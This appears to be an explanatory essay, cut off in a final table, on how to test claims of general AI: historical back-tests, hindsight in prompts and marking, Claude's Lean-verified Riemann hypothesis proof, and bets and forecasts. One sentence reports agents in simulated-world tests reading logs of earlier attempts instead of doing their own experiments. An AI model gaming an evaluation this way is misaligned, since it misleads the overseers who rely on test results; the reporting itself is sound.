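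Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The supply from before 1911 must be smaller, and much of the important physics was in German, which these English collections leave out. Models like GPT-6 Astra were trained on text about relativity, so researchers cannot give them the Einstein test. A model trained without such text will be far weaker, and would almost certainly fail, unless someone finds a way for models to learn much more from each page.

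### Substitutes for the past

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that current models could instead be tested on discoveries too recent to be in their training data. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) had already run a similar test on 51 chemistry papers from leading journals. Three doctoral students divided each paper into its background, the ideas that inspired it and its hypothesis. The system then had to work out the hypothesis from the background, and it largely recovered the main innovation of many papers. But the students had read the hypotheses before writing the backgrounds, which could have contained hints. Most recent papers are also much less revolutionary than relativity.

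Researchers can also invent a world whose laws appear in no book. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends both this and historical back-tests. It argues that if systems pass such tests but still find no new physics in the real world, the remaining laws may be too complicated or too hard to test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, ran AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules and found that they would use any source of information they could reach. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

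*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) would go further and forbid any training on human knowledge. One of its tests is to discover the law of inertia inside the computer game Minecraft without having been taught calculus. This would remove nearly every leak, but it would also exclude every language model, and it would have excluded Einstein, who learned from earlier physicists.

### How hindsight gets into the prompt and the marking

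Excluding later texts from a model's training data doesn't help if the examiners put later knowledge into the question. An examiner who asks the model to explain Mercury's orbit without an extra planet reveals two things nobody knew in 1911: that this anomaly deserved more attention than other anomalies, and that an unseen planet was the wrong answer. An examiner who suggests thinking about a man in a falling lift also gives away the assumption that Zahavy considers the hardest part.

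Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to disguise the question in *AInstein* by turning famous discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model can't simply recite the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much names matter. The study gave a small open model from OpenAI two rival explanations from each of five scientific episodes, two of which were invented, and asked which explanation was the reinterpretation. The model saw each episode with its real names, then with every name replaced, and then with the names replaced and the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data removed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

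| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without names, the model did no better than chance overall. The exception was relativity, the most famous discovery and the hardest to disguise, because a model can recognise the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) whatever its symbols are called. Even on the invented episodes, which it couldn't have read about, the model did much better with the original names, presumably because meaningful names contain clues.

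Hindsight can also influence which answers researchers select. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt of producing a paragraph that resembles Einstein's idea, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one in 5,000 attempts. A researcher who knows general relativity can pick out that paragraph and publish it, but a physicist in 1911 would have had no reason to prefer it to the others.

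Marking a system's answer against the historical one can produce errors in both directions. A marker who looks for the equations of special relativity would give high marks to Lorentz, who had the central ones by 1904 but still believed in the ether. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and simpler than the one Einstein was working on. It implied that the Sun doesn't bend light, which the eclipse of 1919 showed to be false. A system that produced Nordström's theory from the literature of 1911 would have done first-rate physics, but would be marked wrong because its theory wasn't Einstein's.

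Marking is unreliable even for ordinary problems. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Yale researchers and colleagues went through 250 answers that had been marked wrong on physics benchmarks. Only 12 contained a physics error. The rest were marked wrong because of faults in the tests, such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and graders rejecting correct answers.

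### What a sound back-test would contain

A back-test that avoided these problems would need at least the following:

- The organisers publish the training text, the prompt, the number of attempts and the marking rules before they begin. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) did much of this for a test set in altered worlds, with registered plans, two judges for each answer and a human audit.
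- Somebody other than the developer chooses several discoveries from different sciences, and the developer doesn't learn which until afterwards. Some should answer a glaring conflict with the evidence. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts when the accepted theory implied that hot objects give off infinite energy. Others, like general relativity, should have had little evidence calling for them.
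- The organisers question the model about later events and about the discovery itself, and search the training text for later vocabulary.
- The prompt asks for important unsolved problems and the best solution to one of them. It names no anomaly.
- The system submits one paper of its own choosing, so nobody can pick a lucky paragraph.
- Physicists mark the paper on its reasoning, its agreement with the evidence of the time and any new predictions. The organisers compare it with the historical discovery only after that.

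The test also needs cases in which the old theory was right. Astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed didn't exist. A system that always proposes new laws of gravity would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong, while one that always adds a planet would get Uranus right and Mercury wrong. To pass, a system would have to treat the two cases differently using only what astronomers knew at the time.

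Any physicist marking the answers would already know general relativity, and almost every large collection of modern text mentions it. Less famous discoveries would make better tests, because fewer stray documents mention them and the markers are less likely to recognise the answer. They would also attract much less attention, which is a disadvantage only if the aim is to produce a moment like move 37.

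## The Riemann hypothesis proof as a test of the idea

A proof of an open conjecture avoids the leaks that spoil back-tests, because no text a model could have read contains the answer. People working with AI models produced several such proofs in 2026. The most famous came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. This proof is the closest thing so far to the single decisive feat some researchers hope for.

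### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, but nobody has a simple rule for where the next one will be. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. For primes below one million, the formula gives about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

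In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the *zeta function*. For a number *s* greater than 1, it is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum over all the whole numbers equals a product that uses only the primes, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied its *zeros*, the values of *s* at which it equals 0. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand these well. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

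Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to *x*, and the wave grows roughly like *x* to the power of the zero's real part. When *x* is a trillion, a real part of 1/2 gives a scale of about a million, while a real part of 0.7 would give about 250 million. The hypothesis therefore implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are infinitely many zeros, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a proof has to account for all of them, so checking examples is not enough.

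### Why people had named it in advance

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved other results by assuming it was true, but they had no idea how to prove it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. A machine that found a proof would therefore have done something that looked like real invention.

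The Riemann hypothesis had also appeared in writing about AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in December 2024 that people should imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and should feel that way already because the news would predictably come. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints this post alongside Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof, in which he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

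Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky said that a proof would establish general intelligence. Bostrom's story is about a machine that pursues a harmless goal by disastrous means. A canary warns of danger, and an AI could be dangerous without being general. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI.

### From May to October

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes it as the first somewhat famous problem a language model has resolved.

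In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the model worked on it during the football World Cup final, and several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

In August Anthropic reported that it had asked an internal research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

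On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI's version allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published related results the same day. The programmer Simon Willison says the two had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival company. The researcher called the allegations false.

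In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". Understanding AI puts the number at 706, while TNW reported 722 papers, which may be because one counted significant results and the other counted manuscripts. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more solutions, including one to part of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics.

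### The announcement of 20 November

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he and Claude had discovered a proof. He released it with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that software can verify every step. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

He didn't publish a paper. In the note he mentioned a machine-generated version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said it had been a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

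Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the method, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so this limits the number of points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

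Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says the work took about six weeks. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he finished late on 15 November and then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result. The announcement came in the week Anthropic was about to list its shares on the stock market. Alpöge called the timing horrible and denied it was cynical.

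### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. *Mathlib* is a large library of mathematics that people have already written in Lean. On 21 November the volunteers and organisations behind both certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from a blog post published on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge released his code:

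1. The formal statement of the hypothesis must be correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code must compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
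4. The proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

The first criterion is easier to trust because the formal statement of the hypothesis is older than the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the argument. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, adding the statement to Mathlib along with much of the theory of the zeta function.

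Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false result. All of them checked an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

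The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a separate record of checks at MIT. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems he checked include a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but don't cover every function for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

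Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Independent kernels accepted this version too. Most of the original lines were unnecessary, so the original length is a poor guide to how hard the problem was.

### What a proof checker can't settle

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses the problem they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had decided this in advance. Other results from 2026 show what can go wrong when they haven't.

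Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team. They found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The Yang–Mills result raises a more serious problem. Peter Woit, the Columbia mathematician who dismissed the quantum gravity preprint, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the checked theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI advertised. The official description of the prize problem excludes proofs that show a limiting theory exists without establishing certain properties of it. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, and he criticises the physicists who endorsed it. If he is right, OpenAI has presented a valid proof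 as the answer to a harder problem.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs of another conjecture, about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic admitted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the claims in ordinary language. People still need to check the formal statements in both proofs, as they had already done for the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib.

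A checker also can't explain why a theorem is true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all. The Algorithmic Bridge, which collected reactions from several publications, also quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, thinks the proof could rank among the "absolute pinnacles" of mathematics once people understand it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he told the BBC he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

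This lack of understanding makes the proof less valuable to mathematicians but no less correct. It also leaves open how new the ideas are, which matters for judging Claude. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation, and others are working on their own.

### A rival manuscript and an undecided prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI. Masullo had shared his manuscript of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. He says it is incomplete and has gaps, and that Alpöge's announcement led him to release it early.

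If Masullo or someone else repairs the manuscript, a person will have proved the hypothesis at about the same time as Claude. That would undermine Musk's claim that Claude's proof shows superintelligence, because an ability that one person also has isn't far beyond human ability. The proof would still be evidence of AGI, which only has to match people.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from a "pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The rules require publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the prize can't be awarded before the end of 2028.

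The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The institute says the principles behind its rules remain valid, because they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. This standard is reasonable for a prize meant to advance human mathematics, but someone who wants to know what Claude can do has no reason to wait until it is met.

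### Who did what

Anyone who treats the proof as a decisive demonstration of general intelligence must show that experts can confirm it, that people didn't supply the essential parts, and that only a general intelligence could have found it. The November checks meet the first requirement better than any result in physics could.

The quantum gravity preprint that appeared five days later is 83 pages long, a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's code, but no proof checker can establish whether it is right, because a theory of gravity also has to agree with observations.

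It is much less clear whether Claude found the proof itself. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the setting where the same combination might prove the hypothesis. He says Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the subject and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that his description of Claude's parts of the proof draws on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

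The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Claude wouldn't pass under the rule suggested earlier for feats in physics, because Alpöge chose the problem and supplied at least part of the central idea.

Alpöge's account is also nearly the only evidence about the division of labour. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the mathematics but made no claim about AI's role. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it, though a mathematician who has solved the most famous problem in his field also has a strong reason to keep the credit for himself.

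The failed attempt in August suggests that his guidance mattered. Anthropic describes the improved bound as an unintended by-product of asking Claude to attack the hypothesis. But his guidance may not have been the only difference between the attempts. Anthropic may have had a better model by October, and Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with an argument OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

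Anthropic could run a better comparison by giving several other mathematicians the version of Claude that Alpöge used and running another copy without a mathematician. The mathematicians would agree not to look at the published proof, and none of the copies would have internet access. If the unaided copy found a proof, Alpöge's contribution would look much less essential. Future models' training data will probably include text about the proof, so only versions trained before 20 November would be suitable.

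### General ability or strength where answers can be checked

Even if Claude had worked alone, the proof might show only that it is extremely good at mathematics. Mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and a clear result. A developer can let a model attempt thousands of proofs, check each one in Lean, and train the model on those that pass, but nobody can do this with the building firm's bookkeeping job.

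Understanding AI considers a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement for helicopters but isn't mountaineering. She objected that the proof isn't really mathematics, but her comparison also recalls Newell's worry that a machine might succeed at chess by a method that is useless for anything else.

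Comparing Claude to a chess program is probably too harsh, because a chess program can only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. Claude had to draw on many areas of number theory to find this proof, and Alpöge was amazed by how much mathematics the argument used. The proof is good evidence of breadth within mathematics, but it doesn't show whether Claude can remember a client's instruction for seven weeks.

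The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that the proof shows invention even within mathematics. It argues that Claude seems to have used existing mathematics in ways no person could, without creating a new kind, and that Riemann's achievement was to think of the problem. Hassabis similarly said that proposing a great conjecture is harder than proving one. But in Tao's full remark, a new connection between separate areas would have been enough, and the chain of theta lifts may turn out to be one. Mathematicians can't judge this until they understand the argument.

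Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He worries because this includes improving AI itself, which could lead quickly to much more dangerous systems. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. One can accept this argument and still deny that Claude is AGI, because general intelligence also covers tasks that a program can't score, such as planning a wedding.

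Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived goes far beyond the evidence, as LeCun's reply shows. LeCun was referring to *level 5* driving, in which a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. He added that Musk had billions of hours of training data for it, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV also reports that other users objected that the 17-year-old in LeCun's example has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people.

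The first objection is partly right. A teenager who starts driving lessons already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do, so 20 hours understates her relevant experience. The other objection is irrelevant, because a car run by specialised software is no evidence that Claude is general. LeCun's example is still strong evidence against AGI if the definition includes physical skills. But Legg's minimal AGI covers only cognitive tasks, and people disagree about whether driving is one. An ordinary computer task that Claude couldn't learn would be a better counterexample.

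### What the forecasters had expected

Almost everyone expected the proof to take much longer. In October, 35 days before the announcement, Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the proof. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

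A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

The forecasts show how badly people had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they don't show that the system is general. Someone who had expected a proof in 2050 because they thought only AGI could find one could now conclude either that AGI came early or that the problem never required it.

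### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much the choice between these explanations matters. As an invented example, suppose someone thought before the announcement that there was a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that this version of Claude was AGI. To update on the proof, she multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that an AGI working with Alpöge would have found the proof divided by the chance that a system without general intelligence would have found it with the same help.

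If the chances are 50% and 10%, the ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability is 5/14, or 36%. If the chances are 50% and 40%, the ratio is 1.25, so the odds become 1.25 to 9 and the probability is 12%.

| Chance that an AGI would succeed | Chance that a non-general system would succeed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
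| 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.6% | about 83 | 90% |

She could treat the proof as decisive only if she were almost certain that no system without general intelligence could have found it. Many people might have said so before 2026. But the feats of the preceding six months were nearly all in mathematics, and came from models that still had trouble learning on the job. One would expect this if developers had found a way to make models very strong wherever a computer can check the answer. The ratio is therefore probably closer to 1.25 than to 5.

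A surprising proof isn't necessarily strong evidence of AGI. If an AGI had a 1% chance of finding the proof in 2026 and a lesser system had a 0.8% chance, the proof would astonish everyone, but the AGI would be only 1.25 times as likely to find it. Further proofs wouldn't add much evidence because they wouldn't be independent of the first. Six months of bookkeeping by the same version of Claude, without reminders, would be less famous but more informative.

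## Fixing the criteria in advance: wagers, forecasting questions and contracts

Years before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, writers on AI risk named a proof as a sign to watch for. They hadn't agreed on what it would show about general intelligence, so when the proof came, people could interpret it to suit what they already believed. Agreeing on the criteria beforehand should prevent this, but it is hard to write criteria that both sides will still accept after a machine has met them.

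### What people said about chess

In the 1950s Newell and his colleagues believed that building a successful chess machine might mean reaching the core of human thought. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes a bolder prediction that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made in 1979. Hofstadter wrote that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even then.

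In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to win the match, but Hofstadter had already changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, according to The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) remarked that many people were rushing to assure everyone that the machine wasn't intelligent. He agreed, but thought their usual reason, that Deep Blue merely calculated, was a bad one. He compared it to saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. His own reason was that Deep Blue was too narrow, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

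An essay in Time argued instead that Deep Blue had shown a machine could win at chess without a mind. It compared chess to arithmetic, which people need their minds to do. Nobody concludes from this that a calculator has a mind, only that arithmetic doesn't require one.

According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter argues that such changes of view protect human distinctiveness, because people downgrade a task to a mechanical one whenever machines learn to do it. A more charitable explanation is that in 1979 the only excellent chess players were people, who could also talk about poetry. Nobody had seen one ability without the other until engineers built a champion that could only play chess.

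### Telling evasion from learning

Someone who drops a test after a machine passes it may have learned that the test measured something else, or may simply not want to admit that the machine is intelligent. A reasonable rule for telling these apart has two parts:

- She must name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate, and show by other evidence that this machine lacks it.
- She must say what would satisfy her instead, before anyone tests the next machine.

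If her only new fact is that a machine passed, she is evading.

McDermott's complaint about narrowness satisfies the first part, since anyone could confirm that Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation. The argument in *Time* doesn't satisfy it, because it would apply equally to a machine that could do everything a person can. People who accept that argument may be right about minds, but they should have rejected chess as a test before the match, and they have no reason to propose another test.

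To his credit, Hofstadter openly admitted his mistake, but he went further than the evidence when he concluded that playing chess doesn't require thought. Deep Blue showed only that it doesn't require *general* intelligence.

The rule also applies to the Turing test. Critics of GPT-4.5's pass could name abilities that models lacked and that a short conversation doesn't test, such as remembering things from one week to the next. They had learned something, provided they also said what they would accept instead of the Turing test.

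A critic who revises her criteria often enough loses credibility, even if each revision is justified. Suppose she has named five tests, each time saying she was 80% sure that only a general system could pass, and has dropped all five. If each judgement had an 80% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance of five mistakes in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. She is evidently bad at naming tests, so the next machine's result on her sixth test shouldn't count for much, whether it passes or fails.

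### How preparing for a test weakens it

A good test can also become a bad one before a machine passes it. Engineers gave Deep Blue, for example, 480 custom chess chips. As Chollet warned, the more developers prepare for a fixed test, the weaker a high score becomes as evidence of general ability. People often call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a score is the sum of general ability and skill at this particular test, and that the two are unrelated. While the test is obscure, systems differ more in ability (standard deviation 10 points) than in test-specific skill (5 points), so ability accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. A system that scores 30 points above average is probably about 24 points above average in ability.

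Suppose companies then start competing on the test. Some prepare heavily and others don't, so the standard deviation of test-specific skill rises to 20 points. Ability now accounts for only 20% of the variation in scores, and the same 30-point lead suggests an advantage of about 6 points in ability.

Keeping the tasks secret slows this process but doesn't stop it, because developers can train on imitations, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects they did with its puzzles. A critic who blames a high score on preparation should therefore be able to support that claim by testing the same ability in a different format. If the system does just as well on the new test, the critic should withdraw the objection.

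### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it *common knowledge* that AGI is near. Something is common knowledge only when everybody knows it and also knows that the others know it.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% of those seated with two actors who ignored it did. Everyone could see the smoke, but the actors' calm made it embarrassing to react. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm, though weaker evidence of fire than smoke, is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

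Yudkowsky gave several reasons why nothing will do this for AGI. Even inventors may not know how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Experts are also reluctant to commit to specific predictions. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more hesitantly than when they had said AGI was decades away. If experts won't say beforehand what would surprise them, they can explain away each new feat when it happens.

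Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that alarms work as he describes, since people often ignore real ones. She also pointed out that people act on dangers that have no alarm. For example, many governments acted on climate change after years of evidence and argument, without any single event that removed all doubt. She argued that ordinary persuasion can work gradually, and that signals much weaker than an alarm are still useful.

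The Riemann proof supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point, because people had named it as a sign in advance and it still led to argument instead of common knowledge. But Grace is right that agreement can be useful without being universal. Two people who disagree can at least agree to binding terms, and some have tried.

### Two wagers

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 in total, which will go to the winner's chosen charity. Their test is far stricter than Turing's five-minute version. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by typed messages, spending two hours on each interview, or 24 hours in all. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank the four by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human,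 and its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The bet is still open. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes, so their results don't settle it. Even if Kurzweil wins, that will show only that a machine can seem human for two hours, because he and Kapor agreed on a test of conversation, not a definition of AGI.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader bet in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They describe four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as near the limit of human ability. The grouping below assumes that they listed the tasks in that order.

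| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| | Read new novels and answer questions about plot, character and motive |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
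| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| Limits of human ability | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries that change a field |
| | Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

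Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, and may take months. A task counts if it was feasible at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has done it. This keeps Brundage from losing merely because a task had no commercial value and nobody tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

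Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and a system that did everything on the list except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would score seven, so he can't win without at least one of those three. He would lose even if a system could follow films, master new games, draft good legal briefs and write reliable software, though such a system might well be minimal AGI. A win for Marcus would therefore show that AI had not reached the level of the most accomplished people, but it would leave open whether AI had reached the level of ordinary adults.

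The bet also puts the two men's reputations at stake more than their money. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but both pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If the winner kept the money, Brundage would need at least a 10 in 11 chance of winning to justify those odds. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025.

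The AGI Society reports that Marcus cited the bet's ten tasks in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus had signed those criteria twenty months earlier, so he could not have invented them to avoid conceding.

### Questions for forecasters

A forecasting site needs *resolution criteria*, the written conditions under which it settles a question, because thousands of strangers may predict the answer. In 2020 Metaculus opened two questions about when someone would build, test and announce a general AI system. Each requires one unified system to meet four conditions.

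| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
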